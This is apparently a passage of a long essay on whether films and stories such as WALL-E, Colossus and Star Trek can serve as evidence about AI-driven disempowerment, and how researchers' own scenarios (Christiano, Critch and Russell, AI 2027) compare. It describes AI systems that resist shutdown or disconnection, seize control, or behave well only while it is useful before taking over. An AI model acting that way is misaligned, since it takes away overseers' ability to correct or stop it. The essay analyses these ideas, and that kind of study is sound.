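Yudkowsky calls all this a logical fallacy, which is too strong for some of it. Reasoning from what happened in *WALL-E* to what will happen on Earth is certainly a mistake, but one about evidence rather than logical form. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, reposts a summary from LessWrong's wiki that describes fiction as a data set that doesn't represent the real world. That description is generous, because even an unrepresentative data set contains information about something real. A pollster who interviews only golfers has a poor sample of voters but does learn something about golfers, whereas the passengers in *WALL-E* aren't a sample of any real people.

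The complaints about framing are different because they apply equally to true stories. Someone who opens a debate on nuclear power with Chernobyl, a real event, has also chosen the question, set the mood and given everyone a precedent. These complaints are good reasons to be careful about how a discussion begins, but they don't show that anyone has made an invalid inference.

A writer who uses a film only as an illustration doesn't commit the fallacy as LessWrong defines it, because she draws no conclusion from the film. Yudkowsky is stricter. He points out that his essay says people defend their "use of the example", and that he left the phrase in as a deliberate mistake, because *The Matrix* is not an example of anything. He has a point about the word, since an example of a bridge collapse has to be a bridge that collapsed. But he is objecting only to a careless word, and a writer can meet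 the objection by saying "as in the film" and making clear that she is using the film as an illustration.

One of the essay's readers asked whether he could mention a novel about an AI whose moral programming breaks down, if he presented it as one way things could go and not as something that had happened. Another reader, who was writing a paper on self-replicating machines that destroy civilisations, suggested citing fiction only when it is directly relevant, there is a valid reason to credit it, and it won't bias people too much. A third defended film titles as a kind of lossy compression, meaning a shorter version that loses some of the content. Asking "You saw *Matrix*?" is much quicker than explaining a simulated world, but the listener may take the title to mean something the speaker didn't intend.

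Hendrycks and colleagues do fairly well by these standards, because a reader who misinterprets the comparison can check that interpretation against the rest of the text.

Nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether the comparison with fiction biases people too much, or even in which direction. The reader of the paper on killing machines worried that a vivid story would make people overestimate the risk. But when he gave a talk in which he called the machines "berserkers", after Fred Saberhagen's novels, he noticed that some listeners didn't take it very seriously.

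## Can a story improve an argument without being evidence?

Wei Dai thinks it can. In his 2010 reply to *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he agrees that people shouldn't let *The Matrix* or *The Terminator* dominate their thoughts about the future. But he distinguishes insight from evidence, and thinks fiction can provide insight. As an example, he lists several ideas that he took from a single work of fiction published in 1992, and says they have greatly influenced his life.

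For Dai, a main form of insight is a hypothesis that someone had never considered but that deserves more than a negligible probability. Such an insight corrects a failure to think of the hypothesis, rather than a mistaken belief that the evidence has ruled it out.

### Why only a limited mind needs insight

Dai points out that a reasoner with unlimited computing power would not need insight. It would start with a probability for every possible hypothesis and immediately see everything that followed from what it knew. It would have considered comfortable disempowerment without seeing *WALL-E*, but people consider far fewer hypotheses and might not have thought of this one.

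Suppose someone has thought of only two futures with advanced AI. Either people stay in charge, which she thinks is 90% likely, or the machines revolt, which she thinks is 10% likely. Then she watches *WALL-E* and realises that people might also lose control while machines look after them. A likelihood ratio can't account for this change of mind, because she had in effect given the third future a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. She has to add the new future to her list and reassign the probabilities. If on reflection she gives it 10% and shrinks the other two in proportion, they fall to 81% and 9%.

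She added the third future to her list because of the film, but the film gave her no reason to assign it a probability of 10%. To estimate that probability, she needs facts such as how governments have treated people whose work and taxes they didn't need.

A person can gain an insight without forming a new hypothesis about the world. One of Dai's readers gave the example of proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers. A student who is stuck may only need someone to suggest that she assume there are finitely many and then look for a number that none of them divides. (Multiplying them all together and adding one gives such a number, which leads to a contradiction.) The suggestion lets her finish the proof without making any new observation.

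Another of Dai's readers argued that the fact that someone thought of an idea is at least slight evidence for it, because people's ideas have usually been through some thinking and so are more likely to be true than ideas produced at random. A remark in Alex Flint's *When does an insight count as evidence?*, one of the posts Dai was answering, makes the stronger claim that insight has to count as evidence for any reasoner with finite computing power.

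In practice, the fact that a screenwriter imagined something is very weak evidence for it. In a dialogue in *Against strong bayesianism*, one speaker has just had the thought that the universe contains exactly a googolplex of atoms. He wonders whether a higher power planted the thought to help him, and whether he should update on it. The other speaker tells him that evidence of that type isn't worth keeping track of. Screenwriters think harder than that about their ideas, but much of their thinking is about whether the idea will work on screen.

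### The Terminator and the paperclip maximiser

A commenter on Dai's post asked whether fiction wasn't bound to be a main source of insight about things that don't exist yet. Somebody replied, "Not in a sane world," arguing that people should ask directly what could happen, not what would make an entertaining story. They illustrated the difference with the Terminator and the paperclip maximiser.

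The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary, very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and it eventually turns everything within reach into them, including people. It is as fictional as the Terminator, so the objection to citing the film can't just be that it is made up. The two stories differ in what their details are for. The thought experiment uses paperclips because nobody finds them sinister, which helps show that a machine could be lethal without hating anyone. Staples would work just as well. *The Terminator* has a killer that looks like a man and travels through time in order to set up a chase.

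That contrast is a little too simple, though. Another reader said that his early notion of an efficient goal-reaching agent came partly from the T-1000, the shape-shifting assassin in *Terminator 2*. He thought this may later have helped him understand how a process could pursue a goal without being anything like a person, which is more or less the lesson of the paperclip maximiser. He also recognised that the plot was unrealistic. He said a real T-1000 would have killed its target as soon as it had a clear view, and that Skynet, the AI that sent it, could have sent a 100-megaton bomb instead.

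Stories can also give people bad ideas that feel like insights. Another participant in the discussion had thought that Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* gave him an amazingly useful new perspective, but later decided that it had made him paranoid. Dai ended by asking whether people could learn to pick out the real insights, and he didn't claim to have this skill.

The person who had defended fiction conceded the point about serious analysis, but added that most people would never have come across certain ideas about the future if they had had to wait for serious studies. That was a reasonable excuse in 2010. It is weaker now for comfortable disempowerment because, although a film is still quicker, a writer can introduce the idea by sending readers to Critch and Krueger or to Kulveit and colleagues.

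### What can an invented case establish?

Philosophers have a similar dispute about novels. Catherine Elgin, in "Fiction as Thought Experiment" (2014), compares fiction to thought experiments, and both to laboratory experiments. A chemist purifies a substance to make one of its properties easy to see, and people accept the experiment even though the purified sample is unlike anything found in nature. A novelist can similarly arrange events so that readers notice something about how people behave. Readers then have to check whether people outside the book behave that way.

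In "The Epistemic Value of Speculative Fiction" (2015), Johan De Smedt and Helen De Cruz argue that science fiction and related genres can explore a philosophical position more richly than an ordinary thought experiment, partly because readers become absorbed in the story and respond to it emotionally.

David Egan disagrees in "Literature and Thought Experiments" (2016). He argues that people use thought experiments to make arguments and criticise them as arguments, but don't read or criticise novels that way. He accepts that someone can use a novel in a thought experiment. The same seems true of *WALL-E*. The film can be used in an argument, but the person citing it has to provide the argument. The richness that De Smedt and De Cruz value also makes the film harder to use this way, because a viewer who recoils from the passengers' lives can't easily tell which detail repels her.

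A comment on *Learning from counterfactuals*, an essay about what people learn from events that never happened, claims that fictional evidence should be treated like real evidence as long as nobody confuses what it refers to. This is true, but the condition rules out almost every use of fiction as evidence about the real world, since *WALL-E* is then evidence about the passengers in the film and not about real people.

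An invented case can do more than that when the claim is about what must be true. If someone says that people who have everything they need must control their society, one coherent description of a well-fed population whose votes change nothing refutes the claim. The two islands described earlier similarly show that a person can be disempowered without being enfeebled. Invented cases can also draw out value judgements, because people can reasonably say whether a life would be good or bad on the facts given, even if nobody will ever live it.

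An invented case can't show what causes what or how likely an outcome is. The passengers in *WALL-E* grew weak in their chairs because the writers chose that outcome. A story can show that an idea doesn't contradict itself, but not that it could really happen, since many coherent films have spaceships that travel faster than light.

### Would a life like that of WALL-E's passengers be bad?

This is a question about value, so in principle the film can help with it. But the passengers are a messy test case because they are fat, idle, ignorant, absorbed in their screens and unable to change the ship's course, all at once. A viewer who finds their lives awful might be objecting to any of these, and some viewers are probably objecting only to their weight.

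Robert Nozick invented a much cleaner case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Nozick thought people had good reasons to refuse to plug in for life, and he concluded that something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside. He thought they want to actually do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

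This carries over only partly to the starliner. The drinks and the other passengers are real, so the worry about losing touch with reality is weaker than it is for someone in a tank. Nozick's points about doing things and being a certain sort of person apply much better, because the passengers spend their lives lying down. Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which would produce any result in the world that its user could have produced, and he was disturbed by the idea of machines living our lives for us. A ship that cooks, cleans and steers for its passengers is closer to the result machine than to the tank.

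The intuition may be less solid than Nozick supposed. In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and to choose between staying and leaving for real life. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay. Some of people's reluctance to plug in may therefore be reluctance to give up the life they already have. This matters for *WALL-E* because the viewer imagines trading her own life for one in a hover chair, while the passengers were born on the ship and have no other life to miss.

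Even if Nozick is right, his argument concerns what individuals do with their lives, and disempowerment concerns who directs their society. The film's passengers are both enfeebled and disempowered, so a viewer's objection could be to either condition. To separate the two, we can change the plot so that the passengers get out of their chairs, stage plays, raise children, study astronomy and run marathons around the deck, but neither they nor their descendants can alter the ship's course. Viewers who think these energetic passengers have lost something important are objecting to disempowerment, and those who now think everything is fine were objecting only to enfeeblement.

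Rousse's worry that people might lose the ability to care about anything needs yet another version, in which the passengers are fit and busy but nothing matters to them.

### Stories that researchers write themselves

Researchers on AI risk also write fictional scenarios about the future. They don't need to attract a paying audience, so they can leave out the villain and the rescue. They can also state their assumptions and give enough dates and numbers for readers to check their predictions later. Four well-known scenarios do this to very different degrees.

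| Scenario | Is there a villain? | Is there a rescue? | Are the assumptions stated? | Can anyone grade it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Autonomous Economy" | No | No | Mostly in the text around it | Hardly |
| The Production Web | No | No | Yes, step by step | Only on its general direction |
| "What failure looks like" | Only in its second half | No | Yes, in general terms | Only on its general direction |
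| *AI 2027* | Yes | In one of two endings | Yes, with supporting forecasts | Yes, much of it |

"Autonomous Economy" is a short story that Hendrycks and colleagues included in the same paper as their remark about *WALL-E*. In the story, competition leads businesses to hand more and more of the economy to AI, until people can no longer realistically take it back. The story illustrates reasoning that the paper sets out separately, so the paper's argument depends little on it.

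Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's 2023 taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI classifies dangers partly by who would be responsible for them, and it illustrates them with stories. In some, criminals or states use AI as a weapon. In another, the Production Web, nobody in particular is to blame. Companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly their whole job. Companies also automate engineering and other work. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, faster than any person can follow, and a company that insisted on human oversight would fall behind. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and breathable air. The story starts out profitable and comfortable but ends in extinction, so only its middle depicts comfortable disempowerment.

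Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" (2019) starts by rejecting the stock picture of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. In the first half, AI makes people much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, but not the goals they care about. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to make people wealthy on paper than to give them effective control over resources. The measurements keep improving while people gradually lose the ability to steer society. Of the four, this scenario is probably the closest to comfortable disempowerment.

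The second half of the essay has something more like a villain. Training happens to favour some systems that seek influence, and these behave well as long as it is useful to them. Then a crisis sets off a chain of failures from which people can't recover.

A critic can attack the mechanism in each of these three scenarios, for example by denying that automated companies would outcompete supervised ones. But none of the scenarios has a timetable, so a decade of human control wouldn't refute them, because their defenders could say that the process takes longer.

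### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives dates for the events it imagines. An invented company, OpenBrain, automates its own AI research while racing a Chinese rival called DeepCent. In one ending, the resulting AI exterminates humanity in 2030. In the other, people slow down in time and keep control of AI, although a small committee holds much of that control.

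Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, as HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports. He is right in that all scenarios are fiction, but this one contains numbers that can be checked against events. The project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had tried this before in a 2021 blog post about the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could take that post for a garbled but basically reasonable history. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so this is a friendly review.

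The AI Futures Project first graded the new scenario in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of progress on each numerical prediction with the pace the scenario forecast, and puts overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on a well-known programming test was predicted to rise from 72% when the scenario came out to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it had reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

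The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting each one equally would have raised the mean to 75% and the median to 84%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so the project averaged by subject. A graph published with the scenario also contained an error. The length of programming task that AI could complete was growing at 66% of the pace shown on the faulty graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central version of the model behind it.

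The project judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, but admits that some were easy because they were already true when the scenario appeared. The scenario wrongly gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over other American companies; the actual race was closer.

In the latest full grading, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. They had dropped some old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so part of the improvement may come from the shorter list. They thought the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up very well. The next chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate, since they saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects. The leading American companies were also less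 secure than the scenario had predicted. The scenario's largest error was in how much the public would care about AI, at least according to the survey they had chosen.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared the scenario with reality again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, but on a single measure. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, AI is speeding up AI research by an amount that it reaches five months later in the scenario. In August the corresponding measure had been far behind most of the others.

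This may not last. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and a figure near the bottom of that range would presumably shrink the lead or wipe it out. Outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario implies.

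So the grades don't settle how fast AI is advancing, but they at least give people measurements to argue about, which *WALL-E* doesn't.

Even a good grade would be limited evidence, for two reasons. First, *AI 2027* follows one path (or two, after the endings divide), and it wasn't quite the path its authors expected. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes Kokotajlo as saying their timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published. The gradings therefore measure how far reality has departed from the plot, not whether the authors assigned sensible probabilities. Second, nearly all the predictions graded so far are about technology, money and politics before the crisis. We can learn almost nothing from OpenAI's revenue about whether an AI would exterminate anyone in 2030, or whether a committee could stop it.

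Of the four scenarios, the easiest to grade is also the most like a film, with a rogue AI and, in one version, a last-minute escape. The scenarios closest to comfortable disempowerment are the hardest to grade, though they don't have to be. Christiano could in principle have predicted how far reported crime would diverge from actual crime by a given year, but he would have needed a good way to measure unreported crime.

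### The dispute over Klurl and Trapaucius

Yudkowsky gave generalising from fictional evidence its name, and his readers have had to defend him against the same charge. He wrote a dialogue in which two alien robots, Klurl and Trapaucius, argue about whether the fleshy creatures on a planet could ever be dangerous. Klurl takes the danger seriously and Trapaucius dismisses it. The planet turns out to be Earth, and what they find there matches the hypothetical examples Klurl had been giving. Yudkowsky writes in the preface that the piece is best considered as nonfiction with a fictional frame.

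One reader accused him of "cheating evidence into play". The reader thought Trapaucius's arguments were pretty bad on the whole, but he objected that the story shows a character making narrow predictions, has them come true, and keeps emphasising how much more reasonable that character is than his opponent. He thought readers would naturally conclude that the arguments determine the outcome more precisely than they do. He compared it to a story in which a person prays and then wins the lottery. Prayer and lottery wins are both real, but the story is still fictional evidence that prayer works.

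Another reader replied that the lottery story is unfair because most people who pray don't win. A story about someone who fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds would be fair, because that is roughly what happens in life. On this view, a story misleads when an unrepresentative outcome supports its moral. Klurl's lucky guesses are improbable, but this reader thought they didn't support the moral, because Klurl repeatedly denies that he can predict exactly what they will find. Using Earth also gave readers a counter-example to Trapaucius's argument that they knew was real.

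The defender's standard is good, but it can only help people who already know how representative the outcome is. Whether readers find the story fair or rigged will depend on whether they share Yudkowsky's view of the odds. The defender more or less says so, since he thinks the disagreement is really about the world. That is a problem for a story meant to persuade people who see the world differently.

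The critic seems to be right about the effect on readers, whatever Yudkowsky intended. Klurl can deny being a prophet, but readers still see him turn out to be right. The critic suggested that Yudkowsky could have shown many ways for the guesses to narrowly miss. Those would be hard to fit into a feature film, but Yudkowsky could easily have included a few more planets in a written dialogue.

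## What happens in WALL-E, Colossus and Star Trek, and why do the machines usually lose?

A feature film shows one outcome, and in *WALL-E* the people get their ship back. Most of the machines in the other stories that writers on AI risk cite also lose, though in quite different ways, and some of them never set out to seize anything.

### An order nobody could cancel

In *WALL-E*, a corporation called Buy n Large has sold people so much that their rubbish has made Earth uninhabitable. About 700 years before the main story, it moved humanity onto luxury starliners and left robots behind for a clean-up it expected to take five years. The clean-up failed, and by 2805 only one robot, WALL-E, is still compacting rubbish. He falls in love with EVE, a probe sent to look for plant life, and gives her a seedling he has found. When a rocket collects her, he clings to the outside and rides to her starliner,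 the *Axiom*.

The ship's passengers float in hover chairs, looking at screens, while robots bring them whatever they want. A robot in the nursery teaches the infants that B is for Buy n Large, their "very best friend". One passenger, Mary, looks up from her screen after running into WALL-E and discovers that the ship has a pool.

The film shows very little of how people got into this state. It covers most of seven centuries in a few seconds, through a row of portraits of the ship's captains. *Fat Bodies/Thin Critique* (2013), an essay in the journal *The Scholar & Feminist Online*, points out that each captain is fatter than the last. The autopilot, AUTO, also looms larger behind each new captain.

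AUTO looks like a ship's wheel with one red eye. According to the film's production notes, it has flown the ship for all 700 years, and the captain's duties consist of "checking and rechecking the ship's status" with it. In 2110 the head of Buy n Large, Shelby Forthright, decided that Earth was too toxic to save and sent the autopilots a secret directive, A113, never to let anyone return. A living plant would trigger the voyage home, so AUTO has the seedling stolen.

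When the captain finds out, AUTO shows him Forthright's message. The captain points out that the message is nearly 700 years old and that the plant proves Forthright wrong, but AUTO replies that this is "irrelevant."

AUTO, often taken for a rogue machine, mutinies against the captain out of obedience to A113, an order from a man who died centuries ago. The captain has the title, but nobody ever gave him the power to cancel that order. He fails Sienicki and Sienicki's test of agency because he can challenge A113 but can't revise it.

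AUTO locks the captain in his quarters and throws WALL-E and EVE down a rubbish chute. The captain lures AUTO back with a picture of the plant, wrestles with it, stands up on his own and switches it to manual. EVE puts the real plant in the detector and the ship returns to Earth. SF Encyclopedia's remark that the humans are incidental to the victory therefore somewhat understates the captain's role, though he would never have rebelled if the two robots hadn't brought him the plant.

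The switch is on AUTO, and it works the first time the captain reaches it. Any captain in the previous 700 years could presumably have used it if he had a reason to and was able to stand. So the passengers' disempowerment is long but not permanent, and a single fight ends it.

In WALL-E, the recovery comes in the end credits, where drawings in a succession of historical art styles show people and robots restoring the planet together. Stanton had felt that half the audience at a screening expected the humans to die out soon after landing because they couldn't cope. Jim Capobianco, another Pixar director, made the credits sequence to settle the matter. It is the film's only evidence that people who had been helpless for centuries could learn to look after themselves, and the outcome those viewers expected may be more realistic.

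### What Stanton said he meant

The idea for WALL-E came up at a lunch in 1994, as a question about what would happen if humanity left Earth and somebody forgot to turn off the last robot. Stanton liked the loneliness of it, and didn't start from AI or even from the passengers. On the DVD commentary, he says he didn't set out to make a film about consumerism either, but needed consumerism to explain why the planet was empty except for one robot cleaning up.

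Andrew Stanton, who directed WALL-E, has summed up its theme as "irrational love defeats life's programming". The programming includes habits and routines, such as using mobile phones, that he thinks people use to avoid the mess of living and dealing with whoever is next to them. He also said that because the ship's robots do people's work for them, people no longer need to put effort into relationships. In the production notes he describes the film's setting as a universe that has forgotten the point of living.

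This is much closer to Rousse's fear that people could lose the ability to care than to Russell's fear that they could forget how to run their civilisation. It is even further from arguments about who controls the economy or the state. AUTO seems to have come mostly from other films. Stanton intended it as a homage to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and wanted it to be "cold, zeros & ones, calculating, and soulless".

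In an early version of *WALL-E*, the passengers were green, boneless, see-through creatures called Gels, who had a royal family, and WALL-E led the robots in a revolt against them. The audience would have learned only at the end that the Gels had once been human. *Fat Bodies/Thin Critique* cites a DVD feature in which the creative team recall that the Gels weren't very relatable, so the artists gave them ears, noses, legs and stubby fingers until they looked like enormous babies. The plot changed from robots rebelling against cruel masters to a machine controlling pampered people. The makers chose the new story because audiences could follow it and sympathise with the people.

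Even the passengers' weakness in WALL-E is caused by weightlessness as well as disuse. The film-makers consulted a physiologist, Jim Hicks, about both. In a recorded message in the film, Forthright attributes any "slight bone loss" to microgravity and recommends a few laps of the jogging track. Real astronauts also lose bone in microgravity. A writer who uses the passengers to illustrate enfeeblement by AI therefore has to ignore the effects of space travel.

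Ralph Eggleston, the production designer of *WALL-E*, said in the production notes that the film's look was about "what the future could be", not what it was going to be. Nobody in the AI debate quotes him, although this distinction is relevant to it. On Pixar's page about the film, he describes the *Axiom* as sterile, a place where "the passengers don't have to think".

A director's intentions don't settle what a film means, and viewers have drawn other lessons from *WALL-E*. The journalist Rod Dreher thought its people had made themselves redundant by overusing technology, and he took its message to be that technology should serve human flourishing. Patrick J. Ford, in *The American Conservative*, blamed overly close ties between big business and big government. Both readings fit the plot but imply different remedies, so a writer who only says "as in *WALL-E*" hasn't identified which cause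 to worry about.

### The passengers' bodies

The best-known criticism of *WALL-E* is about how it portrays fat people. In Slate's *Fat-E*, Daniel Engber argues that the film treats fat bodies and a ruined planet as symptoms of affluence. He says the comparison works only for viewers who believe that fat people are weak-willed, lazy and stupid, and that the film portrays its passengers that way. They drink liquid cupcakes, never exercise, can barely read and thrash like babies when they fall off their chairs.

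Engber's biological argument is weaker. He writes that differences in people's DNA can explain as much as 80% of the variation in body weight, so it may not matter much whether someone cycles everywhere or flies around in an armchair. Grist replied that the figure applies to people who live in the same environment, and that genes can't explain why obesity rates have risen so fast in a few decades. Grist is right, and the same reasoning applies to the *Axiom*. If everyone on the ship has the same chair and the same cupcakes, genes might account for nearly all the differences in weight between passengers, even though the chairs and cupcakes are the reason they are all fat.

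His social argument is stronger. He points out that obesity in the United States is most common among the poorest people, who consume less than thin, rich people do, so a fat body is a bad symbol of overconsumption. Grist answers that farming, ecological damage and obesity are closely linked. That may be true, but it concerns how companies produce food and doesn't make a fat person a fair symbol of greed.

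*Fat Bodies/Thin Critique* classes *WALL-E* as an "obesogenic" account, one that attributes weight to people's surroundings. It jokes that when Michael Bloomberg, as mayor of New York, tried to ban large sugary drinks, the ban could have been named after Buy n Large, the film's corporation. On this reading, the film blames the corporation, but the passengers' fat still stands for everything that has gone wrong with modern life.

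The passengers' fatness is useful to the film-makers because *WALL-E* has little dialogue, and a body that can't stand up shows the audience at a glance that these people depend on machines. In an argument about AI, the image does more harm than good because it encourages readers to look down on the people who have lost their power, as though they deserved to lose it.

### The machine that wins

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* opens with Charles Forbin sealing his computer, Colossus, inside a mountain. Colossus controls the American nuclear arsenal, and its builders made it impossible to tamper with or turn off, because an enemy could also use an off switch. Almost at once, Colossus announces that it has detected another system, its Soviet counterpart Guardian, and it wants to talk to it.

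The two computers begin communicating in simple mathematics and soon move on to a language no human can read. When the American and Soviet leaders become alarmed and cut the link, each computer launches a missile. The leaders give in. Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys a Soviet oil complex and a nearby town.

After that, the scientists resist skillfully. Forbin meets his Soviet opposite number in secret, and the computers have the other man killed. Colossus puts Forbin under constant surveillance and regulates his meals and exercise, so he persuades it to allow him four private nights a week with a mistress, who is really his colleague Cleo Markham and carries messages to the others. The programmers try to overload the machine, and it has those responsible executed. Technicians start replacing the missiles' arming mechanisms with dummies during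 routine maintenance. Colossus has known about the dummies all along, and it explodes two missiles in their silos to show that it won't tolerate interference.

Colossus then addresses the world and offers a choice between "the peace of plenty and content" and "the peace of unburied death". It promises to end war and to solve famine, overpopulation and disease. It tells Forbin that people will come to love it. He answers "Never!" and the film ends.

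The film breaks the convention that people win, but it is a poor picture of comfortable disempowerment. The machine only promises comfort, just after blowing up two of its own missiles, and nobody has received any by the end. People also know exactly when they lost control and what took it from them. The film does illustrate very well the narrower point that a government may remove an off switch for a sensible reason and then discover that it can no longer switch the machine off either.

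D. F. Jones published the novel in 1966 and later wrote two sequels, which undo its ending. In *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), the machine has governed for several years, and some people worship it while others secretly plot against it. Forbin helps to disable it with advice sent by radio from Mars. The Martians then turn out to want a large share of Earth's oxygen, and in *Colossus and the Crab* (1977) people go back to Colossus for protection. Anyone who cites "Colossus" as the story in which the machine wins should specify the film or the first book.

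### Four machines in Star Trek

Captain Kirk of the original *Star Trek* destroys two of the four machines here by talking to them, the method people sometimes remember him for. He helps to make the third break down by play-acting in front of it, and he keeps the fourth from being fed while his ship fires on it.

In "The Return of the Archons", the crew visit a planet whose people are placid, smiling and mentally joined in what they call the Body. Their ruler, Landru, died 6,000 years ago, but he left behind a computer that bears his name and keeps the peace by controlling people's minds. At a fixed hour the people begin the Festival, a night of riot and assault, and afterward they are placid again. The members of a small underground resistance lose their nerve at the crucial moment. Kirk tells them that people have to earn freedom, but he then defeats the computer for them.

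Kirk and Spock, his logical half-Vulcan first officer, blast through a wall and find the computer, Landru. Its purpose is the good of the Body. Kirk argues that it has destroyed the people's creativity, that the Body is dying because of this, and that the machine is therefore the evil it exists to destroy. The computer then destroys itself. Later, a sociologist whom Kirk has left behind happily reports several domestic quarrels and two proper fights. Spock remarks how often mankind has wished for a world as peaceful as Landru's, and Kirk replies that he supposes mankind was lucky never to get it.

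"The Apple" comes much closer to comfortable disempowerment. A machine called Vaal controls the weather on a warm, fertile planet and keeps a small group of villagers healthy and ageless. Their only work is to feed it fuel when it calls. They aren't weak or fat, but they know almost nothing. They have no children, because Vaal doesn't need any more villagers. They try to kill the visitors when Vaal tells them to.

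Spock defends their society as a "splendid example of reciprocity" and says that it may not be ideal but it works. McCoy, the ship's doctor, replies that some standards are universal, including a right to conditions in which people can grow. Spock answers that people also have a right to choose a system that works for them.

His first argument is serious, because the villagers are in excellent health and seem content. The second assumes that they chose this life, but they have never known another and cannot change it if they come to dislike it. Kirk doesn't consult them either. He realises that Vaal weakens when it is hungry, so he has his crew hold the villagers in a hut to keep them from feeding it while the *Enterprise* fires from orbit. Vaal uses up its reserves and dies. Kirk tells the villagers that they will now enjoy working for a living, and Spock asks whether the crew have just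 driven them out of Eden.

"I, Mudd" is a comedy, but its androids have the most explicit plan for comfortable disempowerment in any of these stories. More than 200,000 of them serve Harry Mudd, a swindler, as their king, but they won't let him leave. They capture Kirk's crew and offer each member what they would most like, including a superb laboratory, a workshop and a chance at immortality, and several are tempted.

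The androids have concluded that humans are too greedy to be allowed to move freely through the galaxy. Norman, who coordinates the others, explains that they will serve people, who will be eager to accept, instead of using force. "Soon they will become completely dependent upon us," he says, and another android adds that people's aggressive instincts will then be under control. Spock rightly calls this "eminently practical".

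The crew win by behaving irrationally. They dance to music that isn't playing, stage a death and throw an imaginary explosive, until android after android seizes up. Kirk then tells Norman that everything Mudd says is a lie, and Mudd says, "I am lying." Norman can't resolve the contradiction and shuts down. The crew reprogramme the androids and leave Mudd in their care. The plan to make people dependent is never tried on a society, so the episode doesn't show, even in fiction, whether it would work.

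In "The Ultimate Computer", Starfleet installs a computer called M-5 to run the *Enterprise* with a crew of only 20. Its inventor, Richard Daystrom, has modelled it on his own mind and hopes that people will no longer have to die in space. At first it does the job very well. When asked to choose a landing party, it leaves out Kirk and McCoy as non-essential. A commodore calls Kirk "Captain Dunsel", after a slang word for a part that serves no purpose, and Kirk is miserable about it, as a real captain might be.

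Then M-5 begins to defend itself. It kills a crewman while taking power straight from the engines, refuses to let anyone disconnect it, and treats a war game as a real battle, killing everyone aboard another starship. Daystrom tries to reason with it and fails. Kirk gets it to agree that it has committed murder and that the penalty is death, and it shuts itself down. That leaves the *Enterprise* defenceless in front of an angry fleet. Kirk keeps the shields down, betting correctly that the commodore will show mercy and hold his fire.

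### A breakdown without a rescue

Forster wrote "The Machine Stops" in reaction to H. G. Wells's more cheerful visions of the future. In the story, people live underground, each alone in a small cell, and press buttons for food, music, baths and conversation. Vashti, who gives lectures on music, has a face "as white as a fungus". Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, wants to see the surface. He climbs out through an old ventilation shaft, and the Machine's repair equipment drags him back.

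Nobody is really in charge in Forster's story. The Central Committee announces changes but doesn't cause them. It yields to "some invincible pressure, which came no one knew whither". Each worker knows his own task better every year and understands his neighbour's less, until nobody understands the whole. This is closer to a structural risk than anything in the films.

The story includes coercion, though it has no mastermind and no mutiny. The authorities destroy infants who look likely to grow up strong, since athletic people would be unhappy in a cell. The people are therefore weak partly because their rulers have bred them to be. The authorities also threaten Kuno with exile to the surface, which they believe would kill him.

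The Machine breaks down slowly. The music develops a jarring noise, the bath water starts to smell, and the artificial fruit goes mouldy. People complain to the committee, then stop noticing. Next the beds fail to appear when they press the button. Eventually the committee admits that the apparatus that mends the Machine itself needs mending, and no one is left who can do it. The light and air fail. Just before Vashti and Kuno die together among the crowds, he tells her that he has seen people living on the surface, who may carry on the human race but can't help anyone below.

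For most of the story, then, Forster describes comfortable disempowerment and enfeeblement together, until the comfort runs out.

### The stories side by side

| Story | Machines in charge | Intent | Who benefits | Off switch | Who resists | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WALL-E* | One autopilot, plus robot servants | Obey an old order | The passengers, in comfort | Yes, on AUTO itself | The captain and some robots | People win |
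| *Colossus* | Two, which join forces | Stop war by ruling | Humanity, if it keeps its promise | None, by design | The scientists and two governments | The machine wins |
| "The Return of the Archons" | One | Keep the peace | The people, except during the Festival | None; Kirk argues with it | A timid underground and Kirk | It destroys itself |
| "The Apple" | One | Keep itself and the villagers going | The villagers and Vaal | Stop feeding it | Only Kirk's crew | It starves under fire |
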